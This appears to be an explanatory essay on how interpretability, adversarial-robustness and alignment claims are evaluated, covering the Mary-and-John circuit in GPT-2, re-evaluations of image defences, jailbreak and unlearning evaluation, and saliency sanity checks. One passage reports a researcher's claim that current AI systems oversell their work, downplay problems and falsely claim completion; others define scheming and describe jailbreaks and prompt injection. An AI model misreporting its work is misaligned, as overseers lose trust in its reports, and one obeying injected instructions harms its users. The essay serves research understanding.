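# Ground truth and its absence: how interpretability and alignment claims are checked

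## What a known answer does for a check

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them on examples until the outputs are right often enough. Claims about what a network does, how it does it, or whether it is safe to use are therefore empirical, and somebody has to check them. Sometimes the checker can compare the claim with a known right answer. Most claims about the inner workings of networks, and nearly all claims about whether an AI system has the aims its makers intended, have no such answer, so researchers score something else.

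Take two claims: "this classifier resists small image changes" and "this part of the network detects duplicated names". They sound about equally technical. But it is much easier to say what would show the classifier claim to be wrong. Take a photograph of a bus that the classifier labels correctly, alter the pixels by less than the limit stated in the claim, and run the classifier again. If it now outputs "ostrich", that picture counts against the claim. It doesn't matter how the attacker found the picture or whether anyone understands why it works, and a sceptic can rerun the whole thing in a minute. (Failing to find such a picture proves less, since the search may have been a weak one.)

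The claim about duplicated names comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), who studied GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the remaining one, and that a few specific components detect the repeat. If someone switches those components off and the model still answers "Mary", they may never have detected anything, or other components may have taken over. The components might also respond to repeated place names, or respond in only six sentences out of ten. Competent people could disagree about whether such results make the claim false, and there is no known answer to check it against.

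Ground truth is the correct answer to a question, known independently of the method under test. A crisp measure is a success measure that competent people apply in the same way and that can show a claim to be wrong. A proxy measure is a quantity that researchers score in place of a property they care about but cannot observe. The textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* gives a simple example of a proxy. If users are known to understand decision trees, the depth of a tree can stand in for how good an explanation it is, with shorter trees scoring better. Everyone who counts the levels gets the same number, so depth is a crisp measure for the claim that a tree has at most five levels. But finding a sixth level would not refute the claim that a reader understands the tree.

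### Looking inside a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token position, which its 12 layers read and update in turn. Activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular input, while its weights stay the same for every input. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, which move information between positions. For the token being processed, a head assigns each earlier token a share of its attention and copies information from it in proportion to that share. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this name has occurred before", that researchers think the network represents, often as a direction in its activations. A circuit is a subset of components that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour.

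Wang and colleagues describe a circuit of 26 heads. Some, which they call Duplicate Token Heads, act at the second "John", attend mainly to the first "John", and pass on the position of the repeat. Other heads use that signal to turn attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

Researchers test such explanations by interfering with the network as it runs. Ablation replaces a component's activation with an uninformative value to see how the output changes. Later components may rely on a head's usual output, and Wang and colleagues found that replacing it with zeros gave noisy results. They instead used averages taken over sentences with three unrelated names. Averages over the original sentences would have preserved the signal being studied. Each of those sentences repeats a name, so the average activation of a head that detects repeats would still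 indicate one.

An interchange intervention, which many papers call activation patching, replaces a component's activation with the value it takes on a different input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the network runs on "the capital of France is" with an activation inserted from a run on "the capital of Italy is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that activation carries something that differs between the prompts. The experiment doesn't test for anything the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

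Neither experiment can settle the claim about duplicated names. If ablating the Duplicate Token Heads hurts performance, the heads matter, but they might matter for some reason other than detecting repeats. If ablating them changes little, the claim may still be true, because Wang and colleagues report that another class of heads does the same job in a different way. They also found backup heads that start copying names only when the usual name-copying heads are ablated, so ablating some heads can change how the others behave.

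Earlier researchers gave a similar label to one head in Pythia-160M, another small language model. They called it a "previous-token head", meaning one that attends to the word just before. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent analyse the head afresh, and the agent's experiments did not consistently show the pattern. They then ran the head on 150 samples of general text, where it attended most to the previous token in 42% of cases. This seems to count against the label, but it is unclear how much, because nobody has fixed the percentage at which a previous-token head stops being one. A defender could also say that the label was meant only for the head's role in the Mary-and-John task, not for general text. Haklay and colleagues only ask whether the label fits.

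The task, by contrast, has a clear right answer. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because a single-token answer is easy to score, and reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues report that the model prefers the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, over 100,000 examples. Preferring "Mary" to "John" is an easier test than producing "Mary" outright, which may explain much of the gap. Anyone can recompute either figure. But knowing that "Mary" is correct doesn't show how the model gets there, and a claim about the mechanism can seem much more credible than it should because the task is so easy to score. Sharkey and colleagues complain that the field has commonly mistaken hypotheses for conclusions, and that faithful explanations are often hard to tell from merely plausible ones.

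### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of difference using a scale from crisp to fuzzy tasks, taken from Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria, so people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks, such as judging what a research paper implies, lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. The post *Benchmarking Real Work* points out that a task can be fuzzy because the goal is unclear or because it is hard to check whether anyone has reached it. The claim about duplicated names has both problems. "Detects" has no agreed threshold, and even if researchers agreed on one, they would still have to infer the mechanism from indirect experiments.

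Fuzziness alone does not ruin a check. Bowkis and colleagues count identifying the objects in an image as a fuzzy task, since it is hard to write down what makes something a picture of a bus, but people are very good at it. So even the classifier claim, the crisp one of the pair, rests on a fuzzy judgement. The check still works because nobody seriously disputes whether a picture shows a bus.

Fuzzy tasks are a problem when people systematically misjudge them. Bowkis and colleagues call such tasks hard to supervise, and give the historical example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists thought light waves travelled. Physicists widely believed in it despite the lack of supporting evidence, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and special relativity in 1905 forced them to give it up. Polling more physicists in 1880 would not have helped,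 because they would have erred in the same direction. But their hypotheses were easy to test, so repeated attempts eventually exposed the mistake.

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, sorts research along similar lines, by how people evaluate it. The easiest work to evaluate only has to make a number go up. Normal science is in the middle, and he thinks humanity has a pretty good record of evaluating it. Conceptual work is the hardest, because the main check is people thinking about it. Claims about circuits probably belong in the middle, since experiments provide evidence about them. That is a reason not to despair of evaluating them, but the good record of normal science comes largely from fields where a wrong hypothesis eventually conflicts with what people observe.

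Alignment claims are harder to check. An alignment claim says that an AI system is really trying to do what its developers or users intend, including in untested situations. Bowkis and colleagues work with a demanding version, the probability that the next AI agent is not scheming, where scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The direct test would be to give the system an opportunity to do serious harm and see whether it does, but no one can do that safely. Researchers therefore use proxies such as honesty tests, staged temptations and experiments on weaker models, and must judge how well the results apply to the system they care about.

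Without a known answer to check against, researchers disagree about how aligned current models are. In January 2026 Leike wrote, in *Alignment is not solved*, that Anthropic's newer models were "a lot more aligned" than those of a few months before. His main evidence was automated auditing, in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third grades the transcript. He called the metric very imperfect but the best available. In April Ryan Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that current systems oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks. Both could be right about what they observed, but they differ over which observations should count as evidence of alignment. Leike does maintain that several areas of alignment research have become measurable.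 An audit that catches a model misbehaving is real evidence against it, though a clean audit is much harder to interpret.

### What a check is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows exactly what is missing. Write the belief as odds that a claim is false. After the claim fails a check,

new odds = old odds × (how often false claims fail the check ÷ how often true claims fail it).

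The fraction is all that the failure contributes. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| | Check A | Check B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims that fail | 90% | 30% |
| True claims that fail | 2% | 20% |
| One failure multiplies the odds of "false" by | 45 | 1.5 |
| One pass multiplies the odds of "true" by | 9.8 | 1.14 |
| Failures needed to shift the odds 45 to 1 | 1 | about 10 |

Someone who starts at even odds on a claim should be about 98% confident that it is false after it fails check A, but only 60% confident after it fails check B. Nine failures on B multiply the odds that the claim is false by 38, and ten multiply them by 58, so it takes about ten failures on B to provide as much evidence as one failure on A.

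They also have to be independent. If all ten share a hidden flaw and so hold or fail together, they count as one failure and the factor is 1.5. If they come in two batches of five that each hold or fail together, the factor is 2.25. Bowkis and colleagues describe the corresponding case in alignment, where ten papers each offer evidence that the next agent is not scheming, but all assume the same theory of how such agents behave. Anyone who counts them as ten separate pieces of evidence will be far too confident.

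Check B is weak, but a patient researcher could still use it, because its error rates are known. If they were unknown, nobody could say how much ten failures should change anyone's confidence in a claim. Suppose the two rates are really the other way round, so that true claims fail 30% of the time and false ones 20%, as might happen if a test penalised correct explanations for being complicated. Then the same ten failures favour the claim by 58 to 1. A Bayesian can rightly average over the possible rates, but if she finds the two arrangements equally likely, the resulting likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and the ten failures don't change her confidence at all. With any other weighting, her conclusion depends on her guess about the check at least as much as on the results.

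The only way to measure the rates is to run the check on claims already known to be true or false, with some of each, and count the results. A dozen of each would give a fair estimate for check A. Check B is weaker and would need more, roughly 300 of each, to tell 30% from 20% by the usual statistical standards.

Cases with a known answer are easy to produce for image classifiers. A researcher can train a classifier with no defence, which is almost certainly fragile, and see whether the attack finds the weakness. The false alarm rate is close to zero anyway, because if a classifier resists every small change, the attack cannot find a picture that fools it. For explanations of networks, *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* states that real-world data contain no ground truth and that simulated data can provide only something like it. Sharkey and colleagues describe one way around this,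 which is to build a small network by hand, so that its mechanism is known, and test the method on it. This gives real error rates for hand-built networks, but a researcher who applies them to a trained model is assuming that the method errs about as often on both. Measuring error rates for a test of scheming would require advanced systems already known to be scheming and others already known not to be.

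## Accuracy under attack, and what was lost when the targets became language models

To test whether an image classifier resists small changes, researchers measure its accuracy under attack. This is the share of test images it still labels correctly when an adversary may alter each one within a stated limit. A common limit is 8/255. A digital photograph stores each pixel as three numbers, for red, green and blue, that run from 0 to 255, and the adversary may raise or lower each number by at most 8. To a person the altered picture looks the same as the original. Written out,

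accuracy under attack = average over test images x of [ minimum over allowed alterations x′ of correct(x′) ],

where correct(x′) is 1 if the classifier gives x′ the right label and 0 if it doesn't. Because of the minimum, an image counts as correct only when no allowed alteration fools the classifier.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that anyone could in principle compute accuracy under attack exactly by trying every allowed alteration. But there are far too many to try. CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs in ten categories, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers each. Within the limit each number can take up to 17 values, so a single image has roughly 10^3780 versions. Researchers therefore search for alterations that produce a wrong answer. Most attacks follow the gradient, which shows, for each number in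 the image, whether a slight increase would push the classifier towards a wrong answer or away from one. The attacker's program moves every number a little in the harmful direction, pulls back any that have passed the limit, and repeats this for a few dozen to several thousand steps.

An attack can fail to find an alteration that would fool the model, and the image then counts as correctly classified. Every success is real, because the attack produces an actual image that the model mislabels. The accuracy left after any attack is therefore an upper bound on the true figure. If a defence's designers claim 80% accuracy at 8/255 and an outsider's attack within that limit leaves 30%, the claim is false, even if the designers' own five attacks all left 80%.

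An outsider who attacks a defence has to stay within the limits of its designers' claim. If they claimed it resists changes of up to 8/255, a picture altered by 20/255 doesn't refute them. Carlini and colleagues want every defence to come with a threat model specifying what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to do. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is often either unfalsifiable or trivially false.

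Accuracy under attack is harder to establish. As Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) explain in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender must show that no method does. Showing this requires a certificate, which is a mathematical proof that no allowed alteration of a particular image changes the label the classifier gives it. The share of test images with certificates is a lower bound on accuracy under attack. If 30% of test images have certificates and the best known attack leaves 45% correctly classified, the true figure is between 30% and 45%.

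Certificates cover only the specific images that have been checked. When Carlini and colleagues wrote, most certification methods worked only on networks designed with certification in mind. The best uncertified defences had estimated robustness that was orders of magnitude better, but those estimates came from attacks and were not proofs.

### Scoring image by image

In an invented example, three attacks run on the same 1,000 test images leave 620, 580 and 600 of them correctly classified. The definition of robust accuracy lets the adversary pick a different alteration for each image, so an image should count as correct only if it survives all three attacks. If 410 images do, the upper bound on robust accuracy is 41%, rather than the 58% measured under the strongest single attack.

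The three totals are not enough to calculate the 410. The attacks fooled the classifier on 380, 420 and 400 images. The number classified correctly under all three could be anywhere from 0, if the attacks succeeded on largely different images, to 580, if the 420 included all the others. The evaluator therefore has to keep each attack's result for every image and take the minimum for each image before averaging. Carlini and colleagues add that in practice the strongest single attack often comes very close to the pooled figure, so a gap of 17 points is larger than one would usually expect.

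Pooling also makes it easier to compare defences. When defence A does better against one attack and defence B against another, their designers can both claim to be ahead. Taking the worst result for each image, with the same limit for both defences, gives each defence a single score to compare.

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on a classifier's robustness, and it can fall considerably when the attacks improve. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 classifier that kept 51.31% accuracy at 8/255 against a standard gradient attack. Against AutoAttack, a fixed set of complementary attacks, the same training method scored 42.43%. Testing with only the gradient attack would have overstated the classifier's robustness by almost nine points, or by more if the true figure is below 42.43%.

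### The re-evaluations of 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues tested how many published defences would survive a determined attack. They took the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed but had not proved that they could resist an attacker with full knowledge of the network. One of the nine was a detector of altered images rather than a defence. They attacked each one within the limits its designers had set.

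Seven of the nine relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. These defences left the gradient missing, random or otherwise useless, so attacks that followed it failed even though images that fooled the classifier still existed. Athalye and colleagues found ways around this and broke six of the seven completely and one partly, publishing the results in the same year as the conference. The two that held up both used adversarial training, in which the designers attack the network throughout its training and teach it the right labels for the altered images. The better known of them kept a modest 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under perturbations of about 8/255, close to what its designers had said.

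One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, shows how a badly chosen attack can make a weak classifier look robust. The encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, like the column in a thermometer, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel either does nothing or flips a whole digit, so an attacker has no slope to follow. The designers knew this and built an attack for the encoded images. They trained the network against it, tested with the same attack, and reported 80% accuracy.

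Athalye and colleagues left the encoding unchanged when classifying an image but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without any encoding gave about 50%, so the encoding had made the defence worse, presumably because the network had trained against weak attacks. In the original evaluation, images made to fool a different network had already lowered accuracy to 67%. An attacker who can see the whole defence should do at least as well as one who can't, so there was already reason to doubt the 80% figure.

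When designers test their own defences, high accuracy under attack can mean either that the defence is strong or that the attack has a bug. Carlini and colleagues recommend checks where the right answer is known. For example, an attacker allowed to change each pixel value by half its range can turn any photograph into a plain grey square, on which no classifier can do better than guess. If accuracy stays high, the attack is broken. They also suggest trying a new attack on defences already known to be weak.

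By 2020, evaluation practice appeared to have improved a lot. More designers were testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence they target. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested this way by their designers rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all when they wrote. They still got around all thirteen defences they picked from three leading conferences.

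Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they studied, but they chose them to illustrate different ideas, not at random, so the result isn't a failure rate for the whole field. Still, they made the choice before they knew the results and reported all of them, and the designers of twelve of the thirteen acknowledged that the attacks worked. The attacks also used old tools. In their view, the designers' own evaluations had gone wrong because designers often reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence and didn't think enough about how to change it for their own.

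One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, kept only the largest activations in each layer and set the rest to zero to spoil the gradient. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 50.0%. Tramèr and colleagues first ran the standard attack for 400 steps instead of the designers' 40, and noticed that it seemed to succeed only by luck. They plotted the classifier's error near a test image and saw flat sections with sudden jumps between them. The gradient in one section gave no information about the next. So they averaged the gradient over 20,000 random nearby points, which smoothed the jumps into a slope, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

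| Defence | Idea | Accuracy its designers reported | Accuracy after re-evaluation | Re-evaluated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Turn pixel values into rows of ones and zeros | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend | Move the image towards a more typical one before classifying it | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | Change the image unpredictably before classifying it | 32.8% | 0.0% | Athalye and colleagues |
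| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | Keep only the largest activations | 50.0% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |

Detectors failed in a similar way. *The Odds are Odd*, another of the thirteen, assumed that adding random noise to an altered image would change the classifier's scores more than adding it to an ordinary one. The paper reported that this test caught 71.4% of the attacks tried, but those attacks left the classifier either unusually confident or unusually close to switching to another label. Tramèr and colleagues instead looked for alterations that gave the image the same scores as an ordinary picture of something else. Once they had also made these alterations stable under noise, the detector caught none of them, though it did flag some unaltered images.

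Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. If they are right, accuracy under attack is clearly defined but hard to measure. Anyone can verify an attack once it exists, but finding it may take an expert. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-tested earlier defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

### The image benchmarks in 2026

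RobustBench (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard that ranks defended classifiers by how well they withstand AutoAttack. AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks and can't adapt to each new defence, so the organisers restrict which kinds of defence may enter. They also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack's results look suspicious.

The precaution makes sense. In late 2020 the leaderboard listed a k-Winners-Take-All network at 18.50% accuracy under a standard attack, although an attack designed for that defence had already cut another such network to 0.16%. The networks had different designs, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a standard attack can miss many of the inputs that fool a network.

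For more conventional defences, the numbers have been fairly stable. The adversarially trained classifier that had 47% accuracy under attack in 2018 had 44.04% on the leaderboard two years later, while a classifier with no defence had 0.00%. The leader at that point had 65.87% under its designers' own attacks and 65.88% under AutoAttack. We would expect such close agreement between separately built attacks if both results were near the true value, but it doesn't rule out a better attack.

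*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best accuracy under attack on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard was 75.28% as of July 2026. An attacker can therefore fool the top-ranked classifier on about a quarter of the test images with changes that people wouldn't notice. On ImageNet, a larger and harder collection of photographs, the best entry keeps 62.12%, even though the attacker's changes are limited to only 4/255. The newest entry dates from 2024, which may mean that progress has stopped or only that designers have stopped submitting.

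Bunzel is mainly interested in how much accuracy classifiers lose on unaltered images when they are made robust to attack. The CIFAR-10 leader classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. On ImageNet the figures are 78.8% and 91.0%. Part of the gap comes from differences in network design. When Bunzel compared each ImageNet entry with an ordinary network of matching design, the defended network was on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images.

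After more than a decade of work, the problem remains unsolved, but researchers can now estimate how far they are from solving it. People would once have described progress only in qualitative terms. Accuracy under attack has risen from 44% in the first well-known adversarially trained classifier to 65.87% in late 2020 and 75.28% in the current leader.

They got this record by asking only whether a classifier resists changes of at most 8/255 to each pixel value. Few real attackers care about staying within that limit, which is a proxy for "looks the same to a person", and a classifier that passes may still fail when someone rotates the picture. Carlini and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that a classifier that can't resist these small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too.

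### The same researchers turn to language models

Several of the people behind the re-evaluations now work on large language models (LLMs), and some of them think the field has lost something in the move. Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr (2026) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that the newer problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older ones. They mark which of seven difficulties affect each of six research areas. The table below compares each difficulty with the older situation for image classifiers and counts the areas affected.

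| Difficulty | Image classifiers | Language models | Areas affected, of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining success | The label is wrong | The output is "harmful", which is a matter of judgement | 6 |
| Bounding the attacker | At most 8/255 per pixel value | Any text, and in some cases changes to the model's weights | 5 |
| Delimiting the data | Separate training and test images | Vast, overlapping text collections that developers rarely publish | 3 |
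| Searching for attacks | Follow the gradient | Text comes in discrete pieces, and people still beat programs | 5 |
| Building principled defences | Adversarial training and certificates | Filters, and training on attacks already known | 5 |
| Measuring harm and usefulness | Accuracy on a fixed test | Another model as judge, and an open-ended range of uses | 5 |
| Reproducing results | A known, fixed network | Closed systems that companies update without notice | 4 |

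Only the work on tampering with training data has all seven difficulties. Membership inference, which means working out whether a particular text was in the training data, has the fewest, with three. The other areas have five or six, and every area has trouble defining success.

Jailbreaks show most directly why accuracy under attack is hard to measure for language models. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safeguards so that it produces harmful content, but "harmful" has no formal definition. Early researchers used a crude proxy, searching the output for set phrases. Later ones mostly have another language model judge it. Rando and colleagues consider this circular, because one model's definition of harm is used to test another. Human judges would help, but those without expert knowledge often can't tell whether dangerous instructions would work.

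Model judges make mistakes in both directions. Many count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless. They can also miss real harm, and this is worse when the defence resembles the judge. Suppose 300 of 1,000 attempts produce harmful text, and the judge recognises 240 of them. Now a developer adds a filter built from the same model. It blocks exactly those 240, and the judge reports that no attack succeeds, while 60 harmful outputs still get through. (The numbers are invented, but Rando and colleagues describe the problem.)

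Attacks on image models could only overstate robustness, because every success was real. With language models, some successes may be false alarms, so the reported success rate can be wrong in either direction and no longer bounds the true rate. Researchers could restore the bound by checking each success by hand, but only for cases where people agree about harm. For the rest, they would still have to argue about what "harm" means.

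Attacks on language models also lack the clear limits set for attacks on image classifiers. An image attack needs a limit on how much the image can change, because if a picture of a cat is turned into a picture of a dog, the label "dog" is correct. A jailbreak has no such natural limit, because the developer wants the model never to produce the harmful text, whatever the input. Yet some inputs seem too trivial to count, such as a request to repeat harmful text the user supplied. Rando and colleagues see no agreed standard for which inputs are valid. Without one, two teams can report success rates for the same model that are barely comparable.

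Finding strong attacks is also harder with language models. A program attacking an image classifier can make small changes to pixel values, using the gradient to choose them, but words can't be changed gradually in this way. People often find the strongest attacks on language models, whereas automated attacks did better than people on image classifiers. A defender therefore can't rely on an automated search to come close to the worst case. In 2025, researchers including Carlini and Tramèr re-tested published language-model defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences failed, much as the image defences had.

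Machine unlearning, another of the six areas, once had something close to ground truth. The original task was to remove the influence of one training example from a network, and success meant the result was indistinguishable from a network trained without that example. A researcher could train that second network and compare the two. Some methods even solved the task exactly.

With language models, the aim is usually to remove a whole subject, such as dangerous biological knowledge or the contents of the Harry Potter books. It is hard to say which training examples that covers, because a model could learn much of the plot of Harry Potter from reviews and encyclopaedia articles without ever seeing the books. The limits of the subject are also unclear when a developer wants a model to lose its knowledge of bioweapons but keep its virology. Even with a perfect list of examples to leave out,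 retraining a large model without them could cost millions of dollars. The retrained model could in principle still serve as the known answer, but hardly anyone can afford to train it.

Researchers test unlearning by proxy, asking the model about the subject it was meant to forget and seeing whether it can answer. Several studies that Rando and colleagues cite found that a model may fail to produce information that is still present in its weights. A correct answer therefore shows that the unlearning failed, but a failure to answer is much weaker evidence that it worked. Similarly, a classifier that has survived an unknown number of weak attacks may not be robust.

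Success is still clearly defined for some attacks on language models. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page, to make the agent do something its user didn't ask for. Evaluators can check whether the agent sent an email it shouldn't have, and some test environments measure such outcomes precisely. Rando and colleagues still mark the area as having trouble defining success, which seems a little harsh for cases like this one. However, attackers can write anything, so a low success rate in the test environment is weak evidence about the worst case.

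### Objections to the pessimistic view

Rando and colleagues discuss four alternative views. One is that the field is finally working on the right problem. On this view, nobody ever needed protection from changes of 8/255. Researchers could invent equally tidy puzzles for language models, such as jailbreaks restricted to a prefix of fixed length, but they have mostly chosen to deal with real attackers, who have no such restrictions. This seems right, since a measure that everybody can apply to an unimportant question isn't obviously better than a rough one for an important question. But people who hold this view still accept that the field has lost its precise measure, and dispute only whether that is regrettable.

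Rando and colleagues dispute the view that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than image attacks. The argument for that view is that a language model only has to avoid certain outputs altogether, while an image classifier must use the label "guacamole" for guacamole and never for a cat, so its right answer depends on the picture. They reply that the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms, so a rule against ever producing it is hard to define and harder to test. They also doubt methods that look for warning signs in a model's activations, because newer attacks defeated similar detectors for altered images.

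Some developers would accept less than robustness. They put several layers of safeguards around a model, keep some details secret, and aim to make failures rare. Rando and colleagues concede that this has clearly protected users, but they worry that outsiders can't rigorously test a system they can't see. They point to cases in ordinary computer security where restrictions on testing led to serious breaches. A company might reasonably reply that it has to protect its users today, and that publishing every detail of a safeguard would also help attackers. Both arguments can be right, since a system may be safer in practice while claims about its safety become harder to check.

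Researchers disagree most directly about whether security is improving at all. Many people in the field say that newer models are demonstrably harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues grant that this may be true on average, but say that worst-case security has barely improved, because most models still produce harmful output when someone attacks them well. They also say that poor evaluations make progress hard to track. That last argument weakens their own subtitle, because researchers who can't measure progress reliably can't be sure there isn't any. In the abstract, they say only that another decade of work "may be failing to produce meaningful progress".

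One clearly harmful answer still refutes the claim that a language model never gives them, and attackers keep finding such answers. Claims of degree have become harder to test. "This version is twice as hard to break as the last" has no agreed meaning when the attacker's limits, the method of searching for attacks and the judge can all change between the two tests.

Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers say whether they aim to expose a real danger or to advance scientific understanding. Those exposing a danger can show that an attack works without measuring harm precisely, but those seeking understanding should pick a small, formal problem where people can compare results, as researchers did with small pixel changes to images. It is unclear how much such problems would teach us about attackers who can type whatever they like. Robustness to small pixel changes was at least a plausible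 minimum requirement for image security, and researchers have not yet agreed on an equivalent for text.

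## How explanations are scored when the true mechanism is unknown

If someone claims that an image classifier labelled a photograph "junco" because of the bird's beak, researchers can't check the claim against a list of the pixels the classifier relied on, because no such list exists. They use proxy measures instead, and a wrong explanation can score well on them.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map is an image the same size as the input that shows which pixels mattered to the network's answer. The simplest method colours each pixel by the gradient of a class score, such as "junco", with respect to that pixel. Adversarial attacks use the same gradient. Gradient maps tend to look noisy, and researchers have devised many ways to clean them up.

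According to Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, people often chose between saliency methods based on visual appeal. To show the danger, they ran some photographs through an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a neural network. The results looked strikingly like the output of some saliency methods. Someone who sees a crisp outline of a bird may think the network used the outline, even though the picture would look much the same for any network.

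Numerical scores can mislead as well. One measure checks whether the map covers the object named by the label. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, an accurate map would highlight the water and score badly, while a map that wrongly highlighted the boat would score well. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, notes that some methods did very well on other measures even though their maps did not depend on what the network had learned.

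Adebayo and colleagues tested for that dependence directly. They drew a map for a trained network, replaced the weights of its top layer with random numbers, and drew the map again. They then worked down through the layers until nothing the network had learned was left, which took 17 stages for Inception v3, a large image classifier. If the map explains what the network learned, it should change a great deal as the weights are replaced.

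Adebayo and colleagues also trained a network on randomly shuffled labels. It memorised the labels of more than 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Its explanation maps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If a method produces the same explanation whether the network was trained on the real diagnoses or the random ones, it does not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

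| Method | How it makes the map | What happened when the weights were scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Sensitivity of the score to each pixel | The map changed (pass) |
| GradCAM | Gradients at the last convolutional layer, giving a coarse map | The map changed (pass) |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradients, with negative values set to zero at each layer | Almost no change (fail) |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Almost no change (fail) |
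| Gradient × input | Gradient multiplied by the pixel's own value | The outline of the bird stayed visible (unclear) |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients added up as the image fades in from a blank one | The outline of the bird stayed visible (unclear) |

In the unclear cases, the result depends on how one compares the two maps. Adebayo and colleagues ranked the pixels by importance and compared the rankings before and after scrambling. The rankings stayed similar if they ignored whether a pixel counted for or against the label, but if they kept the signs, the agreement fell to zero almost as soon as they scrambled the top layers. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the tested methods as fully passing, and notes that the numerical comparison sometimes distinguished maps that looked nearly identical.

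The outline survives because, in a picture of a handwritten digit on a black background, the background pixels have the value zero. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel value makes their importance zero whatever the gradient is, so the digit shows up even if the gradient is pure noise.

### Later work on the randomisation test

Researchers soon began designing methods to pass the test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified existing methods so that the outline largely disappeared after scrambling. This fixed a real defect, but passing the test is weaker evidence for a method that was designed to pass it.

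*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) raised a more serious challenge, reporting that the results depend on the images. If a photograph contains one prominent object, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps of that object because there is little else to highlight. The experimenters therefore built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the sanity check on these images. In one example, where the label depended on an espresso, it highlighted only the espresso when the network had learned the task, and highlighted the other object as well when it hadn't.

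Guided backpropagation did fail in 2018, but that failure didn't show that it ignores the network on every kind of data. The experimenters also knew which object mattered in the espresso images, which isn't known for ordinary photographs. They acknowledged that, in general, nobody knows what the correct map is.

### Faithfulness of circuits

A circuit, such as the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues described for the Mary-and-John sentences, makes a more specific claim than a saliency map. The usual score for such a claim is faithfulness, which measures how well the circuit alone reproduces the network's behaviour when everything else is ablated. For each candidate next word the network computes a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a more likely word. Wang and colleagues compared the logits of the two names:

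faithfulness = (logit of right name − logit of wrong name, circuit only) ÷ (the same difference, whole network) × 100%.

If the whole network puts "Mary" 4 points above "John" and the circuit puts it 3 points above, the circuit scores 75%. A score over 100% means the circuit gives the right name a larger lead than the network does, and a negative score means the circuit ranks the wrong name higher. The whole network scores 100% by definition, so a good circuit has to be small as well as faithful. Wang and colleagues' circuit scored 87%.

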